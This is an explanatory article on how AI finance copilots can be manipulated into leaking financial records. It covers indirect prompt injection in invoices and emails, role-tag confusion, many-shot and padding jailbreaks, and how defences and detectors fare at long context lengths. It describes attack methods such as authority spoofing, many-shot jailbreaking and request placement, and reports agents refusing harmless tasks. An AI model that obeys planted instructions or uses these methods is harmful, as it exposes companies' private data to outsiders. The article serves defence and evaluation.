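# How long-context AI agents are manipulated into leaking financial records, and what defences achieve

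## What a finance copilot can reach, and what it means to make it leak

A finance copilot is a language model built into the software that a company uses for its accounts, email and payments. It acts with the access rights of the employee using it. Staff ask it in ordinary English to find an invoice, check a balance or write to a supplier. It is an agent, which means that it chooses an action, checks the result and chooses again until the task is done. Developers sell their strongest models for this kind of work. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page, for example, lists financial analysis among the uses of the company's most capable generally available model for technical fields.

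The access that makes a copilot useful also makes it a possible route for theft. Anyone who can put text in front of the model has some chance of steering what it does next. If the copilot can open a supplier ledger and send email, an attacker could get it to send bank details out of the company without needing a password or direct access to the ledger. Security researchers call this exfiltration, the transfer of data out of a system to someone who has no right to it.

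### One request, step by step

At an invented company that makes pump fittings, the accounts-payable team pays suppliers with help from a copilot. The copilot can read the team's mailbox, including the PDF invoices that suppliers attach. It can also query a ledger of 4,000 suppliers and their bank details, and send email from the team's address. A clerk asks it to check the bank details on the week's invoices against the ledger and write to any supplier whose details don't match.

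The software places the system instructions and a description of each tool before the clerk's sentence. In the system instructions, the company sets out the copilot's job and its limits. The model reads all of this as units of text called tokens. A token is about four characters long, and 100 tokens make 60 to 80 English words, according to the rule of thumb in Google's *Understand and count tokens*.

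The model only produces text, so to search a mailbox it outputs a tool call, a structured request that gives the mailbox tool and the dates to search. Other software runs the search, adds the emails to the end of the model's input, and runs the model again on the whole input. The model then requests the PDFs and queries the ledger for each supplier that appears on an invoice, and the software adds the PDF text and the bank details to the input in the same way. When one invoice shows an account number that differs from the ledger's, the model writes another tool call, to the email tool, with an address and a message. The software sends the email unless the company has put an approval gate at that point, which requires a person to allow it first.

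Anthropic's *Context windows* describes a scheme in which the input to each turn contains the whole conversation so far, and each output becomes part of the next input. An invoice that the copilot opened at its second step is therefore still in the input at its ninth, when it composes an email. The input shrinks only if the software deletes old material or replaces it with a summary, which is called compaction.

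The ceiling on all this is the context window, the maximum number of tokens a model can take into account at once. System instructions, tool descriptions, tool results and the model's own output all count towards it. The 2026 documentation from three big developers gives nearly the same figure:

- 1 million tokens for each of the four current Claude models, from the cheap Haiku 5.5 up to Fable 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Models overview*;
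- 1,050,000 tokens, of which at most 922,000 can be input, in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*;
- 1,048,576 tokens for Gemini 4 Argon, in Google's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026).

Anthropic's help page *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages, so a million-token window holds about 2,500 pages. Anthropic's *Introducing 100K Context Windows* (2023) estimates that the average person needs more than five hours to read 100,000 tokens. At that rate, a full million-token window would take more than 50 hours to read, so no clerk will have read everything the copilot has.

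Larger windows also let a single mistake expose more records. Suppose each row of the ledger takes 60 tokens. The 9,000-token window that Claude had until May 2023 would have held 150 rows. All 4,000 rows come to 240,000 tokens, about a quarter of a current window, so one over-broad query can put every supplier's bank details into the same input as a stranger's email. Anthropic also warns that a model's accuracy and recall degrade as the token count grows, an effect it calls context rot.

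### Orders and documents in one stream

By the time the copilot drafts its email, its input holds text from the company, the clerk, the ledger and everyone who wrote to the mailbox that week. The model receives all of this text "glued together into a sequence of tokens", as the programmer Simon Willison (2025) puts it in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*. Willison coined the term prompt injection for attacks that exploit this, by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately. Language models have no equivalent defence, because commands and data both arrive as text in the same input.

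Developers instead use role tags, which mark where the system instructions, the user's request, the tool results and the model's own reasoning begin and end in the stream. They train models to rank system instructions above the user's request, and to treat tool results as information to use but never to obey. In principle, commands inside an invoice therefore carry no authority, because the invoice arrives as a tool result.

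Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether the tags do this job in four models. They wrapped the same passages of ordinary web text in each of five role tags and trained a simple classifier to identify the tag from the model's internal activity. Because the words were the same under every tag, the classifier could only learn the effect of the tags. They then rewrapped real users' messages, from 200 conversations per model, as tool results and applied the classifier to them. If tags governed how a model represents text, the classifier should almost always have identified these messages as tool output. Instead, it gave "user" a probability of 76% to 88%, and "tool" never more than 20%. The models represented text that sounds like a user's as user text, whatever its tag. In the pump company's case, the model may represent a line in an invoice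 that reads like a clerk's request much as it would a real request from the clerk.

The mislabelling also predicts what agents do. In 1,000 further attempts, Ye and colleagues hid a fixed command to steal a file in web pages that an agent had to summarise, and varied only the framing around it. The agent sent the file out 2% of the time when the command registered least as user text, and 70% of the time when it registered most. Framing could also sway a model in other ways, but the link held when the researchers controlled for the role that the framing claimed. A more serious limit is that the four probed models have between 20 and 120 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and Ye and colleagues leave larger models to future work.

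If tags don't protect a model, something else must explain why many models ignore planted commands in standard tests. Ye and colleagues attribute this to memorisation, meaning that the models were trained on similar attacks and recognise the pattern. This resistance works against old attacks but gives much less assurance against new ones.

### When the clerk is the attacker, and when the clerk is the victim

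A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something it was trained not to do or that its operator forbids, and the person typing it is the attacker. At the pump company, a clerk might try to talk the copilot into breaking its standing orders. In an indirect prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in content that the agent reads while doing its user's task. In that case, the clerk makes a routine, harmless request, and the hostile instructions are in a supplier's PDF.

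People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking. Willison (2024) complained that writers said "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. A year later, Willison wrote that this confusion leads developers to dismiss prompt injection, because they see a chatbot that can be goaded into an embarrassing answer as its vendor's problem.

A clerk who jailbreaks a copilot that runs on the clerk's own access rights gains little, because the clerk could already open those financial records. This changes if the company has connected the copilot through an account with wider rights than the clerk's, which is a good reason not to do so. An injection, however, lets an outsider use the clerk's rights.

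Training a model to refuse harmful requests does not obviously teach it to catch leaks of financial records. Jailbreak tests mostly ask for things that are plainly harmful, such as drug recipes, whereas accounts-payable teams send emails containing bank details every week. Whether such an email is a theft depends on who wanted it sent and where it goes, so the model would need to check both.

Ye and colleagues ran both kinds of test on the same six OpenAI models, all from 2025, so their results show how different the two questions are. For jailbreaks, they used StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful requests that the user types. Known methods succeeded 0% to 4% of the time. Their new attack, designed to exploit role confusion, succeeded 17% to 52% of the time against the GPT-5 models and more than 80% of the time against the other three. For injection, they gave an agent a file of secrets and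 a web page to summarise, and counted a success when the agent uploaded the file to an outside server. Standard planted commands worked 0% to 2% of the time on five models and 26% on the sixth. The new attack worked 56% to 70% of the time.

The file-upload figures apply to the Tuesday request. The StrongREJECT figures don't, because they measure how well a model resists a hostile user, and reading them as a leak rate would be misleading. The classifier results apply to both settings, since in both the attacker's text passes for something more trusted. Ye and colleagues use "prompt injection" for either setting whenever text impersonates a more privileged role, so a reader has to check which setting each number comes from.

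### Three conditions for a leak

A misled copilot can leak data only when it has what Willison named the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. The third is an outbound channel, meaning any route by which an agent's output can reach an outside party.

The pump company's copilot meets all three conditions through sensible design choices. The ledger and most of the mailbox are private data. The mailbox is also the untrusted content, because anyone who knows the address can write to it. Messages and attachments can contain text that the model receives but a person doesn't see. In *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part III*, research for the security company Trend Micro, Park showed that text hidden in a Word file or a seemingly blank image can reach a model. The email tool is the obvious outbound channel, but links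 and images also count, since a request to an outside server can carry data.

The pattern is common. Willison's list of affected products runs from ChatGPT in April 2023 to Microsoft 365 Copilot in June 2025, with more than a dozen in between. In January 2026, Willison (2026) described a flaw in Superhuman AI, an email assistant, that is similar to the accounts-payable example. When a user asked for a summary of recent mail, an instruction planted in one message caused the assistant to submit the contents of dozens of other messages, some of them financial, to an attacker's online form. The vendor fixed the flaw quickly.

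Willison argues that the only reliable protection is to remove one of the three conditions, and that the outbound channel is generally the easiest to remove. The pump company can't realistically remove either of the others, because the copilot has no purpose without the ledger and invoices by definition come from outsiders. It could remove the outbound channel by blocking email, but the clerk wanted the copilot partly to write to suppliers.

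The trifecta describes when a leak is possible, but not how often one happens. Willison writes that an attacker can "easily" trick a system that has all three. That fits poorly with the 0% to 2% rates that Ye and colleagues measured for standard attacks on most models, and better with their 56% to 70% rates. The trifecta also covers only data theft. An agent with permission to edit the ledger could redirect a supplier's payments without any outbound channel, though the pump company's copilot can only query the ledger.

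### Attack success rate and refusal rate

Most evidence about these attacks comes as one of two percentages. The first, attack success rate, is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's stated goal in a test. It depends heavily on which attacks the testers tried, and on the same models it rose from about 2% to over 56% when the attacks changed. A low rate may mean that the model is robust or that the attacks were outdated, and a buyer can't tell which from the rate alone.

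The success rate also doesn't account for repeated attempts. If an attack works 1% of the time and each try is independent, an attacker who sends 100 invoices has a 63% chance of at least one success. This is why Willison calls stopping 99% of attacks "a failing grade" in application security. Small tests also leave the true rate uncertain, since no successes in 100 attempts is still compatible with a rate of around 3%. The measure ignores the size of the loss too. If the stated goal was to get bank details out, an email with one supplier's account number and an email with all 4,000 each count as one success.

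Refusal rate is the share of requests that a model declines, whether or not declining was right. A copilot that refused every email containing an account number would have a very high refusal rate but be useless. Developers face this problem too. Anthropic revised Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards to cut false positives substantially. Ye and colleagues expect the same problem with data theft, because a model that learns to distrust uploads in general must also distrust the ones its user asked for.

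The refusal rate may not measure resistance to indirect injection at all. The clerk's request to check the invoices is legitimate, so the copilot should carry it out. If it does, no refusal is recorded, whether it ignores the planted instruction or follows it and emails the ledger to a stranger.

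## How a long context weakens a model's refusals

Developers train models to refuse certain requests, and a company can add its own bans in the system instructions. Most tests of refusals use short prompts, such as the single requests in StrongREJECT. A copilot halfway through its work has a much longer input, perhaps 200,000 tokens of invoices, ledger rows and earlier steps, with the request somewhere among them. Since 2024, several research groups have tested whether a model that refuses a request sent alone still refuses it within such a long input.

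Many models refuse less as the input grows, though the size of the effect varies enormously and a few models refuse more. Nearly all the research on this effect concerns jailbreaks, so it applies to a clerk who asks for something forbidden, not to instructions planted in a supplier's PDF.

### Many-shot jailbreaking

*Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) examines an attack that became practical only when context windows grew. The attacker fills the window with an invented conversation in which an assistant answers one harmful question after another, then adds the question they want answered. Researchers call each question-and-answer pair a shot.

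The attack worked on Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 (70B) and Mistral 7B. About 128 shots were enough to make all five models give the undesirable answers on a test of malign personality traits. On Claude 2.0, the attack failed with five shots but worked consistently with 256, in tasks that ranged from insults to violent and deceitful content. Anil and colleagues tested prompts of up to nearly 70,000 tokens, and the success rate on requests for harmful help was still rising at that length. The shots didn't have to match the topic of the final question, as long as they were varied. Shots about discrimination alone didn't get the model to comply with requests about deception, but a mixture of every category except deception did.

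A success rate reveals little while it sits at zero, so they also measured how probable the model found the forbidden answer. They took the natural logarithm of that probability and reversed its sign, which turns a probability of 100% into 0 and smaller probabilities into larger numbers. The average of this quantity followed a power law:

−log P = C × n^(−α) + K

Here n is the number of shots, C sets the starting level, and the exponent α sets how fast the shots take effect. K is a floor that no number of shots can get below. As an invented example, suppose that C is 4, α is 0.4 and K is zero. With one shot the formula gives 4, which is a probability of about 2%. With 16 shots it gives 1.32, or 27%, and with 256 shots it gives 0.44, or 65%. Measured values are often far larger, because a long answer can be worded in many ways and any exact wording is improbable.

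The two constants matter differently to a defender, as a variation on the same invented example shows:

| Shots | C = 4, α = 0.4 | C doubled to 8 | α halved to 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.03% | 2% |
| 16 | 27% | 7% | 10% |
| 256 | 65% | 42% | 27% |

Doubling C makes the model look almost perfectly safe on short prompts, but the protection wears off as the prompt gets longer. Halving α doesn't help with short prompts but helps much more with long ones.

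Anil and colleagues measured the effect of ordinary safety training, and then trained models specifically on attacks of up to ten shots that ended in a proper response. Both kinds of training mostly raised C, the starting level, and left the exponent roughly unchanged. In the invented example, doubling C means the attacker needs 5.7 times as many shots, so reaching 65% takes about 1,450 shots instead of 256. At an assumed 300 tokens a shot, that is 435,000 tokens, less than half of a current million-token window.

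"Many-shot Jailbreaking" suggests that safety training may have left the power law's exponent unchanged because the attack relies on in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its input without any change to its parameters. A finance team uses this ability when it shows a copilot a few correctly coded invoices and asks it to code the rest. Performance on ordinary tests of trivia, logic and common sense followed the same kind of power law as the jailbreaks. Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family also learned faster from the examples, which made them easier to jailbreak. If jailbreaks and ordinary tasks share a mechanism, which the matching curves don't prove, a developer can't train it away without making the copilot worse at its job.

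Adding text to the prompt worked better, at least in one test with 205 shots. Examples of refusals, placed before the attack, cut its success rate only from 61% to 54%. A written warning before and after the attack cut it to 2%. Anil and colleagues left open how much such warnings might impair the model in ordinary use.

The plain version of the attack requires access to the model's programming interface, since ChatGPT and Claude.ai don't let users insert invented turns. This restriction protects less than it seems to, because replacing the usual speaker labels with others changed the starting level but barely affected the exponent. As the examples accumulated, the model's internal representations of the substitute labels became more like those of the real ones, which fits Ye and colleagues' later findings about role tags.

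### Did training fix it?

In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) disputed the more pessimistic conclusion about training. (Panickssery also worked on the original study.) They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 4,000 examples, which included ordinary conversations and many-shot attacks that ended in an appropriate response. This flattened the slope substantially, and on some datasets removed it. Stripping the real role tags from a user's input also helped, and combining the two methods helped most. At 48 shots, the fine-tuned model almost never complied with the attack, and it refused fewer harmless requests than before.

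Ackerman and Panickssery trained on attacks of eight to several dozen shots, while the original study used at most ten. That may be why the slope changed, though neither team tested this explanation. The experiments also stopped at about 8,000 tokens. For one dataset, Ackerman and Panickssery projected that the attack would start to work again at about 256 shots, or 32,000 tokens, which an accounts-payable copilot could exceed in a morning.

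Meta reported an even better result. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the company wrote that targeted training had effectively neutralised attacks of up to 256 shots. But Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, still recorded a success rate of up to 63.5% on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They used HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, whereas Meta built its own tests, so the two results may not be strictly comparable. I would not deploy on the strength of Meta's sentence, however. → 

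Chen and colleagues also found that longer contexts still made the attack more successful on newer models, though success rates started lower. As the number of shots rose from 32 to 256, the success rate on Qwen2.5-7B rose from 22.0% to 39.5%. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 reached only 10.7% and 12.1% at 256 shots. However, the paper's main results report the peak figures for Llama and Qwen at 32 shots, so those models' peak success rates are more certain than how their success rates change with the number of shots.

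### Harmless padding

In *Jailbreaking in the Haystack*, Shah, Wu and colleagues (2025) surrounded a single harmful request with innocuous text on a related subject. A filter could plausibly spot hundreds of harmful questions in a row, but it would have a harder time spotting this attack. They used 80 requests from HarmBench and counted a success only when a classifier judged that the model had actually delivered the harmful content.

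| Model | Success without padding | Success with long padding |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.7% | 58.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.7% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 23% | 29% |
| Mistral-7B | 58% | 54.5% |

Llama's success rate more than doubled. Gemini's rose by the equivalent of about five requests in 80, and Shah and colleagues say they can't tell why it held up without knowing how Google trained it. Only Mistral's success rate slipped, because it became worse at carrying out the requests even though, like the other models, it refused fewer of them as the padding grew.

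The position of the request mattered a great deal. In inputs of 20,000 tokens, both small models were most likely to produce harmful content when the request came at the beginning. Llama became steadily less likely to do so as the request moved towards the end. Qwen refused least often when the request was in the middle, but it also produced harmful content least often there, apparently because it lost track of the request. A browser agent running on GPT-4o was also easier to jailbreak when the request came first.

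Shah and colleagues suggest that software should put the user's request after the long material. Copilots tend to put the clerk's request first and add the tool results after it. Repeating the request at the end would add little overhead, though the study didn't test that fix.

Two studies disagree on whether the padding has to relate to the request. Shah and colleagues found that, on Llama, random web code had far less effect than text on the subject of the request. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, tested Llama and Qwen models at up to 128,000 tokens, filling the window with harmful examples, safe examples, ordinary prose or meaningless placeholder text. On the Llama models, safe examples worked at least as well as harmful ones, and the meaningless text was comparable or better.

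Their prompts, however, also opened with an instruction that pushed the model towards misbehaving. Under a neutral instruction, the models mostly resisted until the input neared its maximum length. The risk also did not rise steadily with length. With question-and-answer examples, attack success peaked at 512 to 1,024 tokens, dropped, and rose again near the limit. A tester who tried only a short prompt and a medium one could wrongly conclude that length made the model safer.

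### Agents with 200,000 tokens of padding

These studies mostly tested models that answer in text. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) tested agents that use tools, which is closer to the copilot's situation. They took tasks from AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful jobs, such as fraud or disinformation, that require an agent to call several simulated tools. Each task also has a harmless counterpart. To limit the effect of planning ability on the results, they chose the versions with step-by-step instructions and a hint about which tool to call first.

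They then inserted up to 200,000 tokens of padding, of four types: random tokens, unrelated fiction, articles and textbook passages related to the type of harm, and descriptions of other tasks. They placed it either before the task, like a history of earlier work, or after it, like material a user adds later.

With random padding after the task, the four models went in different directions:

- GPT-4.1-nano refused about 5% of harmful tasks without padding and about 40% at 200,000 tokens.
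- Grok 4 Fast started at about 80% and refused less as the padding grew.
- GPT-5 kept a very high refusal rate throughout, in tests that stopped at 150,000 tokens.
- DeepSeek-V3.1 refused slightly less at moderate lengths, then more as it approached its 128,000-token limit.

The paper is inconsistent about how far Grok's refusal rate fell. The abstract puts it at about 10% at 200,000 tokens, but the results section describes it as half its starting value, which would be about 40%. No table of the rates resolves the discrepancy, so it is safe to cite only that the rate fell.

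The timing of refusals matters as well as their number, because a copilot that refuses to send an email may already have loaded the whole supplier ledger into its input. Some agents refused only after calling one or more tools. These late refusals were a small share of the total, but long padding made them relatively more common, especially for Grok.

### When lost capability looks like safety

At 200,000 tokens, GPT-4.1-nano refused more, and its score for completing harmful tasks fell to a third. But its score on harmless tasks also halved, from 80% to 40%, and Grok's fell to zero. An agent that can't complete harmless tasks won't complete harmful ones either, so a lower score on harmful tasks doesn't show that its safety training is working.

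Counting the harmful tasks an agent completes can be misleading, because a long input can make the agent less able to finish tasks as well as less likely to refuse them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent given a short input refuses 80 of 100 harmful tasks and completes 90% of the rest, which makes 18. With a long input, it refuses only 40 but completes just 10% of the rest, which makes six. Measured harm has fallen by two thirds even though the agent refuses half as often. If the developer then releases a model that completes 90% of the tasks it accepts on long inputs too, but still refuses only 40, it will complete 54 harmful tasks.

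The refusal rate can mislead too. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered many of the extra refusals. A confused agent may give up, and Grok refused some harmless tasks. With 800,000 tokens of padding, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate fell back while its performance kept getting worse, which growing caution does not easily explain. Any test of a long-context copilot therefore needs harmless tasks of the same length alongside the harmful ones.

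Padding after the task generally reduced performance more than padding before it. This appears to conflict with Shah and colleagues' finding that an early request made harmful answers more likely. Both findings could be true if an early request weakens refusals at 20,000 tokens and the agent loses track of a multi-step job at 100,000. This is a guess, since the studies used different models and tasks. Hadeliya and colleagues also accessed three of the four models through an intermediary service, whose own filters may have affected the results.

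### Why refusals weaken

In-context learning is the explanation for many-shot attacks with the most direct support. Chen and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B a fixed harmful request after one, two, four, eight and 16 harmful examples, and recorded the models' internal activity. With one example, the activity resembled that for other harmful requests. It moved towards the pattern for harmless requests as the number of examples increased, and by 16 it resembled that pattern instead.

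They interpret this drift as temporary fine-tuning. In their derivation, each example shifts the model's internal activity much as a small training step on that example would, although the parameters don't change. The drift itself was measured, but its equivalence to training is an approximation that assumes the shifts are small enough for their effects to add together.

A single example of a refusal, placed after the request, cut the attack's success rate on Llama from 63.5% to 4.2%. Placed at the start of the input, the same example only cut it to 58.0%. This supports the idea that each example pushes the model towards refusing or complying, but if those pushes simply added up, position shouldn't matter so much. The idea also doesn't easily explain Kim and colleagues' results, because safe examples shouldn't teach a model to be harmful. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, before instruction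 training, harmful examples did work better than safe ones, as the idea predicts. After instruction training, the model was more resistant to harmful examples and less resistant to safe ones.

Diluted attention is a more natural explanation when the padding is harmless. A language model spreads a fixed total of attention over the tokens before the one it is processing. If it spread that attention evenly, a 50-token request would get 10% in a 500-token input and 0.1% in a 50,000-token one. Real models are far more selective, so researchers have to measure whether a request actually loses its share.

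Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*, tested how the length of reasoning affects refusal in Qwen3-14B, a model that reasons in text before it answers. They first isolated a pattern of internal activity that accompanies refusal. Removing it raised compliance with harmful requests from 11% to 91%, and adding it cut compliance with harmless ones from 94% to 1%, so the pattern controls refusal in this model. They then varied the length of harmless puzzle reasoning from 1,000 to 47,000 tokens. As the reasoning grew longer, the pattern weakened for harmful requests and barely changed for harmless ones.

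In a narrower test, from 1,000 to 4,000 tokens, attention to the harmful words also fell relative to attention to the puzzle. To test whether this mattered, Zhao and colleagues switched off six of the attention components (called heads) in which the decline was strongest. The refusal signal weakened more than when they switched off six at random. This is good evidence that those heads support refusal, but weaker evidence that a context full of invoices would have the same effect, because the padding was the model's own reasoning rather than documents.

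As a context gets longer, any unsafe passage in it usually becomes more diluted. *LongGuard* (2026) separates the effects of length and dilution, but in safety filters (models that classify text as safe or unsafe). When the researchers lengthened inputs with harmless filler, the share of unsafe inputs that the filters caught fell from 76% at about 250 tokens to 25% at 32,000. When they repeated the unsafe passage instead, so that it wasn't diluted, the share fell only from 85% to 68%. Length alone thus accounts for roughly a third of the drop. The proportion may be different for a model's own refusals, which these tests didn't measure.

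Shah and colleagues' result with web code is a problem for the simplest version of dilution, in which irrelevant tokens should dilute a request as well as relevant ones. They hypothesise that a model largely ignores irrelevant text, so only relevant text draws attention away from the request. Kim and colleagues' success with meaningless text counts against this hypothesis.

A third proposal is that developers train refusals mostly on short inputs, so a harmful request inside a long input is unlike anything in the training data. *LongSafety* (2025) supports this with its finding that most of the 16 models it covers gave safe responses less than 55% of the time on long-context tasks, and that safety on short inputs poorly predicted safety on long ones. Ackerman and Panickssery's success with longer training examples also fits the proposal, but their examples taught the model about a particular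 attack as well as about length. The proposal remains a hypothesis because none of these studies trained two copies of a model on the same safety examples at different lengths, which would be a clean test.

Shah and colleagues moved the same request to different positions and the results changed, so position has an effect in the models they tested. The cause of this position bias is unsettled. They suggest that models give more weight to nearby text as they write, and that safety training usually shows a refusal immediately after a request, but they tested neither explanation. If the second is right, position bias would be a symptom of short training inputs.

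### Results on newer models

In *For Research Purpose Only* (November 2026), He and Li reran both older attacks as baselines for a new one. They averaged success rates over HarmBench and AdvBench, another set of harmful requests. With 256 shots, many-shot jailbreaking never worked on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It succeeded 2.5% of the time on the open models DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.5, 44% on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 68.5% on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Whatever fix OpenAI used had evidently not become standard across the industry.

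The haystack attack rarely worked on any of those five models, with average success rates between 0.5% and 3%. But He and Li's runs used only about 3,000 tokens each, compared with 20,000 in Shah and colleagues' position tests. The runs show that a little harmless padding no longer works on these models, but not what a lot of it would do. The three commercial models are also older than Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, so a company that buys one of these newer models should ask for results at the context lengths its copilot will reach.

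A long input can also build up over a conversation. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) tests recent open models against a simulated hostile user who keeps pressing after a refusal. The share of safe responses fell from nearly all at the start to about 45% by the eleventh level of the conversation, and one model, Gemma-4-26B-A4B, dropped to 15%. Responses kept getting worse even though the user's later messages were generally less objectionable than the early ones. The earlier requests and partial concessions still in the context may have contributed to the decline, although the researchers caution that accumulated context may not be the only cause.

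## How planted instructions work in long documents

When a clerk asks a copilot to check the week's invoices, the copilot may obey an instruction that someone outside the company put in one of the PDFs. Long inputs also weaken refusals, but that matters little here because the clerk's request is harmless.

In a 50,000-token bundle of invoices, the planted instruction may be only a sentence or two long. A detector, a filter that looks for planted instructions, has to find it among the harmless text. The instruction may also sit anywhere in the bundle, and models treat text differently depending on its position. A person is unlikely to notice it either, because a clerk who might spot an odd line on a one-page invoice won't read the whole bundle.

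### Attacks on four kinds of document

Most injection benchmarks use inputs of a few hundred tokens at most. *LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) uses inputs of thousands to tens of thousands of tokens. It covers four tasks: reviewing a research paper, screening a CV, reviewing a code change, and summarising an email thread and drafting a reply. GPT-5 wrote 100 documents for each task, in stages to keep each one coherent. A second set contains real documents, including papers that the ICLR 2024 conference rejected and emails from Enron.

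The planted text had a different goal in each job: a score of 8 or 9 out of 9 for the paper, a pass for the candidate being screened, approval for the code change, and the attacker's link in the email summary. The email goal is closest to the risk of a finance copilot leaking records, because a link can carry data out. The other three goals corrupt a judgement without moving any data.

Liu and colleagues tested five simple attacks from earlier research and one of their own, authority spoofing, in which the planted text claims to come from someone entitled to give orders. Every attack succeeded on every paper and CV against an undefended Llama-3.1-8B. On emails, against the same model, the older attacks succeeded 20% to 25% of the time and authority spoofing 70%. The gap was wider on GPT-4.1, where the older attacks on emails worked at most 2% of the time and authority spoofing 68%, so testing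 only the older attacks would have made its email summaries look almost safe.

Authority spoofing succeeded 61% of the time on the more recent GPT-5.6, averaged over the four jobs. The model produced the attacker's preferred result 8% of the time even without planted text, since some code changes deserve approval. For Qwen3.5-9B, the figures were 98% and 10%. These rates come from document tasks with no filter in place, so they aren't general injection rates for frontier models.

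Results on the real documents were similar, except that authority spoofing worked only 42% of the time on real CVs. It worked every time on real papers, emails and code changes.

### Defences that work on short inputs

Six of the defences in the benchmark try to keep the model on its task. Liu and colleagues tested them all against authority spoofing, and compared the results with those on three benchmarks with short inputs:

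| Defence | Attack success, short benchmarks | Attack success, LongPIBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28% to 67% | 98% |
| Repeating the task after the document | 28% to 62% | 96% |
| SecInfer, which spends extra computation on each answer | 0% to 1% | 91% |
| MetaSecAlign 8B, a Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned to resist injection | 0% to 1% | 78% |
| PromptLocate, which finds planted text and deletes it | 0% | 45% |

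A written warning and markers around the document worked no better than repeating the task. MetaSecAlign 8B resisted attacks best in emails, where 40% succeeded, but it failed on every paper and CV.

Length may not explain the whole gap, because the 78% may come from authority spoofing, a stronger attack. Liu and colleagues say the comparison used the same combination of the older tricks on every benchmark, but 78% is exactly MetaSecAlign's average across the four jobs under authority spoofing. The undefended figure of 98% is also uncertain, because the attack results for the same model average 89%.

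A controlled test in the appendix isolates length better. Liu and colleagues kept the paper, the attack and the model fixed, and changed only how much of the paper the model received:

| Text supplied | No defence | PromptLocate | MetaSecAlign 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 92% | 13% | 0% |
| Abstract and two sections | 93% | 19% | 2% |
| Full paper | 98% | 45% | 78% |

The attack already worked 92% of the time on an abstract, so its success hardly depended on the extra text. The added length mainly defeated the two defences that had worked on short inputs. One problem with the last row is that it repeats the averages over all four jobs. The results for paper review alone are 56% for PromptLocate and 100% for MetaSecAlign, but the rise is steep with either set of numbers.

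The test can't isolate the cause of that rise, because added text both dilutes the planted instruction and changes the distances between that instruction, the user's request and the model's answer.

The benchmark has other limits that matter for a finance copilot. The model receives each whole document in a single pass and calls no tools. The defence results come from one small model and its fine-tuned version, and Liu and colleagues warn that they may not apply to the stronger 70B version of MetaSecAlign. With 100 documents per job, each rate has a margin of error of up to about ten percentage points.

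### The same questions at two lengths

A better way to measure the effect of length is to ask the same questions of short and long versions of the same text. *MINE* (Phan, Pham and Nguyen, 2026) started with short encyclopedia passages, each paired with a question. GPT-5.4-mini then expanded the text on either side of the sentence containing the answer, without giving the answer away. This produced 694 matched pairs, whose long versions average 4,032 words, or about 4,900 tokens. The planted instructions were for unrelated tasks, such as writing an advertisement.

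Without a defence, length made little difference. Averaged over five attacks, success went from 87.2% to 87.4% on Llama-3.2-3B, from 70% to 76% on Llama-3.1-70B, and from 76% to 73% on Qwen3-30B. The defences varied much more, as the results for Llama-3.1-70B show:

| Defence | Success, short text | Success, long text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 76% |
| Reminder not to follow instructions in the text | 43% | 81% |
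| Warning about malicious content | 51% | 80% |
| Markers around the text | 57% | 58% |
| User's question repeated after the text | 29% | 25% |

Phan and colleagues say the reminder and the warning failed because of dilution, meaning that a short notice loses its influence in a long input. Their results for Qwen3-30B don't fit that explanation well, because the reminder made hardly any difference at either length and the warning worked slightly better on long text. The collapse on long text may therefore be a weakness of one model.

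Repeating the question remained effective on all three models, and attack success fell slightly on each as the text grew. This fits Shah and colleagues' advice on where to put the user's request. Repeating the question is probably worth doing, but it isn't a dependable defence, because authority spoofing still succeeded 96% of the time against it in LongPIBench.

Phan and colleagues propose a defence, also called MINE, that cuts the text into short passages, represents each as a list of numbers, and keeps those most similar to the user's question and to one another. It doesn't look for attacks, but an order to write an advertisement has nothing to do with the question, so MINE usually removes it. With this defence, the average success rate of attacks stayed below 2% at both lengths on all three models.

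The filter did worse on Llama-3.1-70B against an attacker who knew how it worked. Attack success reached 5% on short text and 23% on long text, and the share of questions that the model answered correctly fell from 85% to 65%. The filter would also suit accounts-payable work less well than these quizzes, because a planted instruction about bank details is relevant when the clerk asks about bank details. It also relies on ordinary sentences, and Phan and colleagues warn that it may split tables badly, a drawback for ledgers and invoices.

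### Why detectors flag nearly everything or nearly nothing

A company can screen documents before the model reads them, instead of making the model more resistant. Liu and colleagues tested nine detectors, and most fell at one of two extremes. Two flagged every harmless document, while two others flagged nothing and so missed every attack. Meta's Prompt Guard flagged at most 4% of harmless documents but missed 37% of the attacks on code reviews and 98% of those on emails. Attention Tracker came closest to balancing the two kinds of error. It missed at most 21% of attacks on any task but flagged 23% to 43% of harmless documents, which would mean at least 230 false alarms a week for a company that receives 1,000 harmless invoices in that time.

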